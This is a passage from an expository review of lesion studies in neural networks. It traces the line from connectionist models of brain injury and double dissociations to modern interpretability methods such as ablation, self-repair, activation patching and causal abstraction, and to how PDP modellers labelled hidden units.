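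The main result is good evidence that one injury can cause several kinds of error, but weaker evidence about actual patients. The network was trained on only 40 words, and the researchers made up the features of meaning by hand. A few patients make semantic errors with hardly any visual ones, which is hard to explain if damage almost anywhere in the network produces both. Some of those patients may have an injury at a later stage, where the brain turns meaning into speech, and the network had no such stage.

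### Which parts of the design mattered

McCloskey's objection to the reading network applies here too, because one network's success doesn't show which of its properties was responsible. Plaut and Shallice therefore changed the design piece by piece. They tried other arrangements of layers and connections. They thought the rule for deciding what the network had read was rather arbitrary, so they added a stage that turned meanings into sounds, so that the network produced its own response. They also replaced backpropagation with a learning procedure more plausible for a brain, and added abstract words, which they gave fewer features of meaning than concrete ones.

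The mixture of errors survived these changes. It also made no difference whether they cut connections, removed units or added noise to the weights. They concluded that the symptoms of deep dyslexia depend on four properties:

- distributed representations of spelling and meaning
- learning by gradient descent, meaning small changes that reduce the error
- attractors for word meanings
- richer meanings for concrete words than for abstract ones

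Plaut and Shallice also published the work as a book. The publisher goes further in its description of the book, citing the similarity between damaged networks and damaged brains as support for the view that the human mind works on similar principles.

This comparison was much closer to what Pinker and Prince had asked for than a single successful simulation would have been. Goldsmith relied on it to show that a connectionist theory is about what many networks have in common. But it did not prove that attractors are necessary, because all the networks compared had them and it could not show what would happen without them.

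Blanc, McAuley and Wiles (1997), in *Are Attractors Necessary in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia?*, ran the missing test. They trained a feed-forward network, in which activity passes from letters to meaning without looping back, on the same 40 words. They then deleted weights or added noise, and scored the responses by the same criteria. Visual, semantic and mixed errors again occurred together above chance, wherever the network was damaged. They explain that words with similar spellings have similar input patterns and words with similar meanings have similar output patterns, so disturbing the link between input and output tends to produce a word similar in spelling or meaning.

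Their report is a single page and gives no error rates, so it is hard to tell how closely the two kinds of network agree. The mixture of errors was the main evidence for attractors, but it no longer supports them over a simpler network. Attractors may still be needed to explain other symptoms.

### Living and non-living things

Some patients lose much of their knowledge of living things but still know about tools and furniture, and others show the opposite pattern. In 1991 Martha Farah and McClelland proposed that memory is divided by kind of information, rather than by category as these cases seem to suggest. One part holds perceptual features, such as shape and colour, and another holds functional features, such as what a thing is for. In their account, knowledge of living things depends more on the perceptual part.

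Suppose "zebra" has 8 perceptual features and 2 functional ones, while "hammer" has 5 of each. An injury that destroys half the perceptual features leaves the zebra with 6 features out of 10 and the hammer with 7.5. An injury that destroys half the functional features leaves the zebra with 9 and the hammer with 7.5. The first injury harms the animal more and the second harms the tool more, although no part of the system is reserved for animals or for tools.

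A network built this way can imitate both kinds of patient, but it rests on the assumptions that the network has separate parts and that living and non-living things depend on them unequally. Steven Small and colleagues had argued that separate parts were unnecessary, and that the features of the words would produce such deficits in an undivided network. A modeller has to examine the network's components to find out which explanation is right.

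Thomas and de Wet (1999), in *Stochastic double dissociations in distributed models of semantic memory*, trained a divided network and an undivided one on each of two feature sets, Small's and one that followed Farah and McClelland's scheme. They gave each network 1,000 random lesions. On average, opposite deficits appeared only when the network had separate parts and the two categories relied on them differently. This supports Farah and McClelland more strongly than their own network could, because it shows that neither condition is enough alone.

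Such comparisons get harder as networks grow. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, warned that large networks would be almost as difficult to analyse as brains. This may not matter to a modeller who only wants to show that a network can behave like a patient, but deciding whether the network contains separate modules requires understanding how it works.

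### The argument from double dissociation

Patients with opposite deficits were important evidence long before connectionism. If an injured person can walk but not run, the two abilities may still depend on the same parts of the body, because running is more demanding and a bad knee affects it first. A second patient who could run but not walk would rule out that explanation. Psychologists call such a pair a double dissociation, and many took it as proof that two abilities depend on separate modules.

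Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* gives reading scores for a famous pair of patients. KT could read every regular word and every made-up word but only 47% of irregular words, a pattern called surface dyslexia. WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones, a pattern called phonological dyslexia. According to the dual-route theory, KT had lost the mental dictionary and WB had lost the spelling-to-sound rules.

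The inference has problems even without neural networks. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but not prawns. These cases don't show that people have separate digestive systems for the two foods. Nearly all the machinery is shared, and the double dissociation comes from some small chemical difference.

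In 1995 Plaut offered a counterexample from a damaged network. The patient PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones, while CAV could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones. Plaut damaged the version of the deep dyslexia network trained on both kinds of word. Removing connections between the letters and the hidden units mostly impaired its reading of abstract words, and removing connections to the clean-up units mostly impaired its reading of concrete words, even though the network has no module for either kind. Concrete words have more features of meaning, so they benefit more from the clean-up loop, while abstract words depend more on the direct path from the letters.

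Bullinaria accepted the result but thought the dispute was largely about the word "module". The two damaged sites do different jobs, and the two kinds of word depend on those jobs to different degrees. That description is fair, but it doesn't justify the traditional inference. A psychologist who saw only the two patterns of reading would have inferred a boundary between concrete and abstract words that the network doesn't have.

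In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained the same kind of network on past tenses under three conditions and produced opposite deficits by interfering with learning.

| Condition during training | Regular verbs correct | Irregular verbs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of connections missing | 75% | 22% |
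| Regular ending inaudible 60% of the time | 38% | 97% |

The last condition imitates a child who has trouble hearing the faint sound at the end of "liked". The modellers deleted the ending from the answers the network was learning, which is not really damage to the network, so it is no surprise that the network left the ending off. They also admitted that a real hearing problem would affect irregular verbs too. But a psychologist would know only how the children spoke, and might well conclude from the two deficits that regular and irregular verbs have separate mechanisms.

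### Small networks and large ones

Bullinaria and Chater looked for double dissociations in an undivided network with 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs. The network learned to copy its input to its output, except that it reversed the last three digits when the first four were all 1s or all 0s. This gave 224 regular patterns and 32 exceptions. Removing one connection caused errors on 50% of the exceptions and only 0.4% of the regular patterns. Removing a different connection caused errors on 41.5% of the regular patterns and none of the exceptions.

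This apparent counterexample arose because the network was small. Suppose an output unit's net input is +3, the sum of contributions of +8, −4 and −1 from three hidden units. Removing the largest contribution changes the total to −5, and the output unit switches off. In a network this small, each hidden unit is almost a module by itself. If the +3 came from a hundred small contributions, losing any one of them would barely change the total.

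When Bullinaria and Chater used larger networks for their 1995 article, the double dissociations disappeared. Only one kind of deficit remained, in which exceptions suffered more than regular patterns. Regular patterns support each other during training, as "mint" helped "tint" in the reading network, so destroying them takes more damage. Bullinaria reports that avoiding the misleading effects of small size can take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

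A large undivided network can therefore imitate KT, including pronouncing irregular words as if they were regular. Bullinaria's own reading networks, when damaged, could not imitate WB. So this pair of patients remains a difficulty for the view that one undivided network alone turns spelling into sound.

Larger networks can still show double dissociations. In later simulations with 100 hidden units, Bullinaria trained a network on irregular items about 30 times as often as on regular ones, so that their frequency roughly cancelled the advantage of being regular. Light damage then harmed regular items more, while heavy damage harmed irregular ones more. The result required a careful balance between frequency and regularity, but this isn't absurd as a model of language, because irregular words tend to be common. Rare ones usually become regular or drop out of use.

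### Picking two cases out of a thousand

Random lesions can also produce a double dissociation by chance, if researchers look at enough of them. Suppose a network performs two tasks, A and B, and every lesion removes the same number of randomly chosen connections. After a lesion, the average score on each task is 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The scores have a correlation of 0.5, since a lesion that is bad for one task tends to be bad for the other. The standard deviation of the difference between them is then

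√(10² + 10² − 2 × 0.5 × 10 × 10) = 10 points

The average difference is zero, so the network has no tendency to lose one task before the other. If the differences follow a bell curve, a gap of 25 points is 2.5 standard deviations from the average. About 0.6% of lesions will produce a gap at least that large in favour of A, and another 0.6% will produce one in favour of B. Among 1,000 lesions, we should expect about six of each.

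A researcher could pick one lesion with scores of 83% on A and 57% on B, and another with 56% on A and 82% on B. Together, they look like a textbook double dissociation. The chance of finding such a pair is about 0.3% with ten lesions and over 99% with 1,000.

In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) damaged a network with 200 hidden units that had learned the plurals and past tenses of more than 2,600 words. They made 1,065 copies, removed a random 3% of the connections from each, and plotted the scores for different types of word against each other. Most copies had moderate, unremarkable deficits. Some copies at the edges of the plots did much better on irregular nouns than on regular verbs, and others did the reverse. Juola and Plunkett compared this to a hospital, where most head injuries lead to no publication and the unusual patients get written up.

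Their design made extreme results easier to find. They lesioned the network when it was performing worst in training, because they expected it to be most sensitive to damage then. Its vocabulary also included only 20 irregular nouns at that point, so a single noun changed its score by five percentage points. But Thomas and de Wet found a similar pattern with their four combinations of network and training set. On average, only one combination produced opposite deficits for living and non-living things, yet they could find a double dissociation in all four by selecting rare lesions.

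Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, tested Plaut's result in a simpler network with no hidden units. They trained ten networks and made ten copies of each, giving 100 simulated patients. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always harmed concrete words more than abstract ones. After damage to the connections from letters to meaning, most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. The researchers took this as a double dissociation from a single site, but they counted any difference between the two kinds of word, even where all the copies had similar scores, and a neurologist would want a much larger gap.

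The consistent effect of damage among the meaning units is more informative, because nobody had to select cases to see it. Reporting the results of all the lesions guards against lucky pairs. Thomas and de Wet suggest doing the same for patients, by comparing the spread of deficits in a model with the spread in a group of patients who have similar injuries. Chance also poorly explains the most extreme patients. In the worked example, a gap as large as KT's 53 points would occur less than once in ten million lesions.

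### Does the kind of damage matter?

Modellers have damaged networks in at least five ways. They cut connections, add noise to the weights, remove whole units (the same operation as zero ablation in a language model), add noise to the units' activations, or multiply all the weights by a number below 1. For years most modellers used one method and assumed that the others would give the same results. Plaut and Shallice had compared three of the methods and found no important differences, and Bullinaria and Chater had found none in their 1995 comparison.

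Others used the differences to explain diseases. In 2007 Matthew Lambon Ralph and colleagues trained a network to name animals and man-made objects. Cutting connections impaired naming in both categories, while adding noise to the weights impaired the naming of animals more than objects. They suggested that the two kinds of damage correspond to two brain diseases with different symptoms. In a 2011 model of language, he and other colleagues treated cut connections as damage to the brain's white matter and noisy weights as damage to its grey matter, without checking whether the results depended on this assumption.

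Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, tried to replicate the 2007 result twice. One replication succeeded and the other failed, a difference they traced to the training items. When they trained the network on a different set of animals and objects, taken from a 2004 study of the same model, cutting connections gave it more trouble naming objects than animals. In 2007, the same damage had affected both categories, while noisy weights had impaired the naming of animals.

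They found two causes, both in the statistics of the training items. One was how often features occurred together within each category, which Lambon Ralph and colleagues had already pointed out. The other, which the 2007 article had not discussed, was that the categories differed in their average number of features per item. So the supposed link between a kind of damage and a disease depended on how the modellers had described animals and objects to the network.

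Guest and colleagues then tried all five kinds of damage on a model of everyday routines by Matthew Botvinick and Plaut, in which the network has to carry out actions in the right order. Four had equivalent effects, as the older studies would have predicted, but reducing all the weights had a different effect. This casts doubt on Bullinaria's recommendation to reduce the weights as a smoother substitute for removing connections when a network is too small.

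The kind of damage mattered in the naming model because its deficits depended on statistical differences between groups of training items, which played no direct part in the deficits of the routines model. Guest and colleagues concluded that when different kinds of damage have different effects, the training items probably explain this more than the network's design does. A modeller who links one kind of damage to a particular disease therefore needs to show that the result holds for other reasonable training sets. Modellers also need to check that the choice of damage makes no difference before they treat lesions as "relatively atheoretical", which was one of Plaut and Shallice's reasons for recommending them.

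## Ablating and swapping activations in today's networks

Interpretability researchers damage a network to learn about that network, so they don't have to show that it resembles anything else, as the modellers who imitated brain injuries did. But they still have to work out what the damage proves. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) distinguishes necessity from sufficiency. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it removes the behaviour, and sufficient if it can sustain the behaviour on its own. Faithfulness scores measure sufficiency. Ablating a part while the rest of the network runs as usual tests necessity, but less reliably than it seems to.

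### What removing a part can show

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, help a model choose the right name. The table gives the model's logit difference for three ways the heads might combine.

| Heads working | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed | Their contributions add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Only one | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If either of two attention heads is enough to produce a behaviour, removing just one changes nothing, but removing both destroys the behaviour. A researcher who removes one head at a time will conclude that neither matters.

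*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats the three cases as OR, AND and ADDER gates, and shows that a test misses different parts depending on whether it corrupts a clean run or restores a corrupted one. Corrupting B in a clean run and restoring A in a corrupted run both produce the middle row. If either head is enough on its own, the score stays at 4 in the first test, so B looks useless, but rises from 0 to 4 in the second, so A looks like the whole mechanism. If both heads are needed, the score falls to 0 in the first test and stays at 0 in the second. Most methods for finding circuits corrupt a clean run, so they tend to leave out redundant parts.

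When removing a part does destroy a behaviour, the researcher still doesn't know what the part computes, or whether it computes anything. Suppose a part outputs 5 on every input, and later layers adjusted to this during training. Setting it to zero could wreck the model's answers, although the part carries no information about the input. Replacing it with its average, which is also 5, would do no harm. The choice of replacement may matter less in practice than this example suggests. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared zero, mean and resampled replacement and found that removing the same components changed the same predictions to within seven points. Even so, the methods can agree that a part matters without showing what it computes.

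### Lesions in a microprocessor and in language models

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, then disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked which games still ran.

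Disabling 1,565 of the transistors had no effect, and disabling another 1,560 stopped all three games. The rest were needed for only one or two games. Each transistor does a tiny part of some general operation, such as adding two numbers, which any program may use. Because disabling some of them stopped only Donkey Kong, a lesion study might have wrongly concluded that those transistors were specific to that game. The lesions correctly showed which transistors each game needed, but it would be a mistake to name a part after the behaviour that stops without it, especially when the researcher has tested only three behaviours.

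Lesions might be more informative in language models than in a chip, because language models are trained and an attention head does far more than a transistor. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The LLM Language Network*. Neuroscientists locate a person's language areas by comparing brain activity when the person reads sentences and when they read lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues made the same comparison in 18 language models and picked out the units that responded much more strongly to sentences. Ablating these units severely damaged the models' performance on language tests, while ablating randomly chosen units did not.

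This is better evidence than the Donkey Kong transistors, because the researchers chose the units by their activity before they knew what damage would do. The comparison with random units also rules out that any damage of this size would have had the same effect. But a unit that prefers sentences to made-up words could be responding to grammar, meaning or just familiar words, and the ablation doesn't show which. The ablation also gives only half of a double dissociation. The other half is hard to get, because a language model receives every task as text, and a model that has lost language may fail at reasoning too. When the researchers used neuroscience's tests for reasoning and for social understanding, they found specialised units in some models but not in others.

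### Self-repair

Real language models often behave like the redundant pair in the table. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let the later layers react. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because later layers also use the layer's output, but it was smaller for most layers and prompts.

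The later layers were compensating. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which often lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70% of the loss, so ablating a layer that directly contributes 2 points would produce a net loss of only about 0.6. Wang and colleagues had suggested that the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units. But this model was trained without dropout, so self-repair must have at least one other cause.

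Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text and found that the repair was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head. They traced perhaps 30% of the repair to normalisation, a step that divides the residual stream by its overall size before the model computes its logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the other components' contributions slightly larger. Suppose the right token's logit is 10 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 9.5. If normalisation then scales this up by 2%, the logit is 9.69, so it has fallen by 0.31 instead of 0.5 even though no other component has changed what it does.

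Backup heads are a larger problem. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name mover heads from GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Removing the eight known backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. To look for backups, they measured each head's importance with the main heads present and again with them removed, then ranked heads by the increase. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general.

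The word "backup" suggests a part that waits until something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such parts are active all along. They gave four models pairs of true and false statements and varied the signal in one important component by degrees. A dose of 1 leaves the signal as it is, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 substitutes the signal from the opposite statement. If another component only switches on when the signal is lost, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. Instead, most followed a straight line:

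contribution = baseline + slope × dose

Suppose the baseline is 0 and the slope is −1. At full dose the component contributes −1, which works against the right answer. At a dose of 0 it contributes nothing, and at −1 it contributes +1. Someone who compares only the intact and ablated models will see the component's contribution rise by one point and call it a repair, even though the same linear relation between dose and contribution holds throughout.

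Of the 81 components the researchers tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at other doses fairly well. If the researchers are right, zero, mean and resampled ablation are just different doses, which would help explain why their results sometimes differ. But the researchers chose components whose outputs already favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may be lower among other components.

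*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that repair usually has several sources. After ten heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, the repair totalled 0.97 logits. Changes in the contributions of other heads and MLPs accounted for 0.51 of this, and the rest came from normalisation and from heads that normally suppress the predicted token. The 0.51 is a net figure that could include both true backups and counterweights, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

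Layers also counteract each other in undamaged networks. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer added. When they strengthened the earlier layer's output, the next layer counteracted it more strongly. They suggest that one layer adds several possible interpretations and the next removes the wrong ones, though they didn't test this directly. GPT-2 has backup heads but doesn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't account for all self-repair.

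Ablating a component measures its contribution minus however much the rest of the network compensates for its loss. Small effects are particularly hard to interpret because, McGrath and colleagues suspect, the network compensates most for the loss of its most important components.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Patching is supposed to show where a network stores a piece of information. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues disrupted a model's processing of a subject, such as the Space Needle, and then restored its original activations one place at a time. Restoring certain middle layers did the most to recover the right answer, "Seattle". They then edited the weights of an MLP in that region, and the model gave a different city. This seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stored the fact.

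If patching finds where a fact is stored, edits to that fact should work best at the layers where patching has the largest effect. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) by editing many facts at many layers. They found almost no relationship between the effect of patching and the success of edits, which often worked well at layers where patching had little effect for that fact. They found a relationship for one of several other kinds of edit, but even there, the choice of layer predicted success far better than the patching result did.

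Patching identifies where information passes during a particular run, while an editor needs to know where a change will override that information, so the findings of Hase and colleagues do not show that the patching results were wrong. A later layer could replace "Seattle" with another city without having stored the original fact. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the fact was stored, although Meng and colleagues had used it as evidence of that.

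### Swaps with a predicted result

A stricter test uses a claim about what a part computes to predict the result of each intervention. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed one such test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. It replaces activations wherever the claim implies that doing so should make no difference.

Suppose a researcher claims that one part of a model signals whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers, and does nothing else. Testing this claim takes four steps.

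1. Run the model on 27 + 64, which requires a carry, and check that it answers 91.
2. Replace the part's activity with its activity on another sum that requires a carry, such as 38 + 45.
3. Replace the activity of every part that the claim treats as irrelevant with activity from random sums.
4. Repeat this for many sums and measure how much of the model's performance survives.

If the claim is correct, the model should still answer 91. If the part also carries the last digit of the answer, the model might answer 93, because 38 + 45 ends in 3. The test's main weakness is that vague claims pass easily. For example, a claim that every detail of the input matters to every part allows no replacements, so it can't fail.

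An interchange intervention tests a claim about what some of a network's activity represents by replacing that activity with activity from another run and checking whether the answer changes as the claim predicts. For example, the claim might be that certain activity represents the carry in addition. The base sum is 27 + 64, and the donor is 18 + 11, which needs no carry. In the method taught at school, 7 + 4 gives 1 and a carry of 1, and then 2 + 6 + 1 gives 9, so the answer is 91. With the donor's carry of 0, the tens digit would be 8 and the answer 81. The researcher copies the activity from the donor run into the base run. An answer of 81 supports the claim. An answer of 91 would mean that this activity makes no difference, and 29 would mean that it holds the donor's whole answer. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer.

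This test comes from the theory of causal abstraction, under which an algorithm describes a network correctly if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the corresponding changes in the network. The test examines a step between input and output, so it comes closer than a score based on unaided outputs to what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness.

It is hard to decide which changes to the network correspond to which changes to the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, credit the connectionists of the 1980s with showing that trained networks tend to develop distributed representations. The carry probably doesn't have its own neuron, but it might depend on the sum of two neurons' activity. If a researcher plots one neuron's activity against the other's and rotates the axes by 45 degrees,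 the sum lies along a single axis, and the researcher can swap that value alone. Distributed alignment search learns the best rotation by gradient descent. It performs many swaps and adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, until the network gives the answers that the algorithm predicts.

Geiger and colleagues used this method on a network that had learned to compare two pairs of objects and answer yes if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. The researchers couldn't match the algorithm's variables to groups of individual neurons, but they could once they allowed a rotation of the network's activations.

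### When the mapping does the work

A rotation is a linear map, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. They proved that any algorithm that solves a task can then pass as a description of any network that solves it, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if an infinite one, as all finite texts do.
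- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Every layer has some state that would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof depends on how much an unrestricted map can compute. If a layer still contains all the information about the input, the map can compute the value of any variable the algorithm uses. After a swap, it can set the layer to whichever state produces the answer the algorithm predicts. The map then carries out the algorithm itself, even if the network does not normally use that algorithm.

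The assumptions are mostly reasonable for language models, though the second and third can fail. But a proof that such a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible, non-linear maps. They began with a small network for comparing two pairs. With linear maps, the fit became much worse in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network handles each comparison. With non-linear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map gave the predicted answer in over 80% of swaps.

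The results for language models were more extreme. The researchers used the indirect-object task and a simple algorithm that first works out the order of the names, which they tested on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because they break its fifth assumption. An untrained model has no learned mechanism to find, so the map must have learned the task itself.

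Massaro's complaint about connectionist networks applies here almost unchanged. A flexible enough map can make a network appear to follow any algorithm, including one it has never learned. Massaro worried about the flexibility of the network that served as the theory, whereas here the theory may be a simple three-step algorithm and the flexibility is in the map that connects it to the network. A similar remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can fail to fit, like the networks without hidden units that Massaro preferred. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect fit only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. But some networks appear to store information in non-linear ways, so Sutter and colleagues had no principled reason to prefer linear maps, which is the dilemma in their title.

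Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that under a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs any program. They grant that a network implements an algorithm even under an unrestricted map, because a researcher can still use the map to control the network's answers. But they deny that every such claim is a good explanation. If a child really solves the pair-comparison task by checking each pair, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces or shapes. An explanation of a network should likewise predict its behaviour on inputs that weren't used to find it.

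Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. Their maps had low accuracy on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. Ordinary held-out sentences had not exposed the problem because they used familiar names. A claim about a network's algorithm should therefore hold for new kinds of input, not only for new examples of the same kind.

The reply is weaker where Geiger and colleagues write that even flexible networks could not learn the maps whose existence the theorem guarantees. That is true of one algorithm for comparing pairs, which copies the first object and does the rest in a single step, and which never got much above 50%. But the networks easily learned the maps for most of the other algorithms, which is why the result is worrying.

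### Linear maps can mislead too

The danger remains even when the map is linear. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described an illusion that can arise when researchers patch a single direction in a network's activity. It can arise, for example, in a network with three hidden units that repeats its input. The first and third units copy the input, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first has no effect on it. For an input of 3, the units are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. For an input of 7, they are (7, 0, 7) and the output is 7.

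Suppose a researcher patches the direction halfway between the first unit and the second, copying its value from the second run into the first. The direction weights the two units equally, so the patch adds 2 to each. The units become (5, 2, 3), and the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, the same as in the second run. The researcher may conclude that this direction carries the input to the output. But the first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is never active in normal use. Only the third unit normally carries the input to the output, and the patch didn't change it.

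Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in the indirect-object task and in factual recall. They also linked it to editing, which could explain Hase's result. An edit may work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use for that fact.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the name "illusion" was too harsh. In a network with distributed representations, the direction in which one layer writes a feature may not exactly match the direction the next layer reads, so part of a genuine feature may lie in directions that later layers don't use. This is a sound objection to calling a patch misleading only because it uses such directions. But the patch in the three-unit example is still misleading, because the network's normal computation doesn't use the patched direction at all. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out more generally that agreement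 under interventions doesn't show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a version of the problem that doesn't depend on ignored or inactive directions. They show how a linear map can join two real but unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output. They tested a rule that no competent speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are".

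A simplified case shows how a map can make a model appear to follow this rule. Suppose two values describe the model's state after it has read the subject. The first is gender, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The second is number, and the model continues with "is" when it is negative and "are" when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so "man" is (−1, −1) and "woman" is (1, −1). A linear map can describe the same states by gender and by number minus gender, which turns "man" into (−1, 0). Copying the first value from "woman" changes this to (1, 0). When the map is reversed, number becomes 0 + 1 = 1, and the model continues with "are". Gender appears to control the verb only because the map mixed gender into the second value.

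The researchers trained such maps on a Pythia model with a billion parameters, and the swaps had strong effects in many layers. Nobody would propose this rule, so it was unlikely to mislead anyone. Carrying a one is a more plausible mechanism, and Mueller and colleagues had included it in their benchmark. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answers more than 99% of two-digit sums correctly, but researchers had been unable to find the carry in it using rotations. Sutter and colleagues followed a rotation with a slightly more flexible linear map on only two dimensions, and swaps like the one from 91 to 81 began to work.

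They had three reasons to doubt that they had found the real carry. First, the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. When they repeated the analysis on subject-verb agreement, which the model does compute, the two directions could line up. Second, they could use the difference between carrying and non-carrying sums to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would never do. Third, when they ablated the two dimensions, the model still answered 98.8% of sums correctly, compared with 99.1% before and about the same after they ablated random dimensions. The researchers acknowledge that self-repair could be hiding a larger loss, so the ablation would not be convincing without the other two results.

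## Naming what hidden units and features represent

Sutter and colleagues knew which variable they were looking for when they searched Llama for a carry. Researchers more often start with a unit that is active on only some inputs and have to decide what it represents. PDP modellers hoped that training would produce units with meanings they could name. In *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, Hinton described a major goal of the field as finding learning procedures that make internal units "come to represent important features of the task domain".

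### How PDP modellers read their networks

Hinton's best-known example is the family-tree network in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986). It learned two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian, with the same shape. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "father", it had to produce the right person, "James". Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input showed who was related to whom. These units fed into only six hidden units, so the network had to represent each person with six numbers.

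After training on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, the network correctly answered most of the questions about the other four. Simple association could not have produced these answers, because the people in those questions had appeared only with other answers during training.

To label the six units, Hinton drew the weights each received from the 24 people, with every English person directly above their Italian counterpart. One unit separated the two nationalities, another had three levels of weight that matched the three generations, and another distinguished the two branches of each family. Hinton had also made every weight shrink slightly after each update, so weights that didn't improve the network's performance shrank toward zero, which made the diagrams easier to read.

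These labels are unlikely to be wishful thinking. If the signs of a unit's weights were random, the chance of a perfect split between the 12 English and 12 Italian people would be about one in eight million. The evidence is weaker that the rest of the network used the units as their labels implied. Testing the network on the four held-out facts could have shown that it had learned nothing general, but not that the "generation" unit had the wrong name. A direct test would have been to change that unit's activity and check whether the answer moved up or down a generation.

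Reading weights by eye is impractical in a larger network such as NETtalk, which had 80 hidden units and converted English text into speech sounds one letter at a time. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) therefore used hierarchical clustering to compare whole patterns of activity.

1. For each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as k, average the hidden units' activity over many words.
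2. Join the two averages that are most alike into a group.
3. Keep joining the closest patterns and groups until one tree contains everything.
4. Look at the branches and name what the members of each have in common.

The main division in NETtalk's tree was between vowels and consonants. In *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, Rosenberg (1987) added factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions. The network appeared to have arranged vowels by height and place of articulation, although Rosenberg reported that the modellers had used no articulatory features.

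Clustering produces a tree from any data, even random numbers, and someone who knows phonetics will probably find a name for a few of the branches. Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore tested whether the same groupings would recur in three networks trained from different starting weights. The final weights were completely different, but the trees were nearly the same, and the division into vowels and consonants recurred.

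Jeffrey Elman applied clustering to words in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990). He trained a recurrent network to read short sentences one word at a time and predict the next word. At each step, its hidden units also received a copy of their own previous activity. Each word had its own input unit, so the input did not encode the word's grammar or meaning. When Elman averaged the hidden activity for each word and clustered the averages, the resulting tree separated nouns from verbs and, within the nouns, living things from objects.

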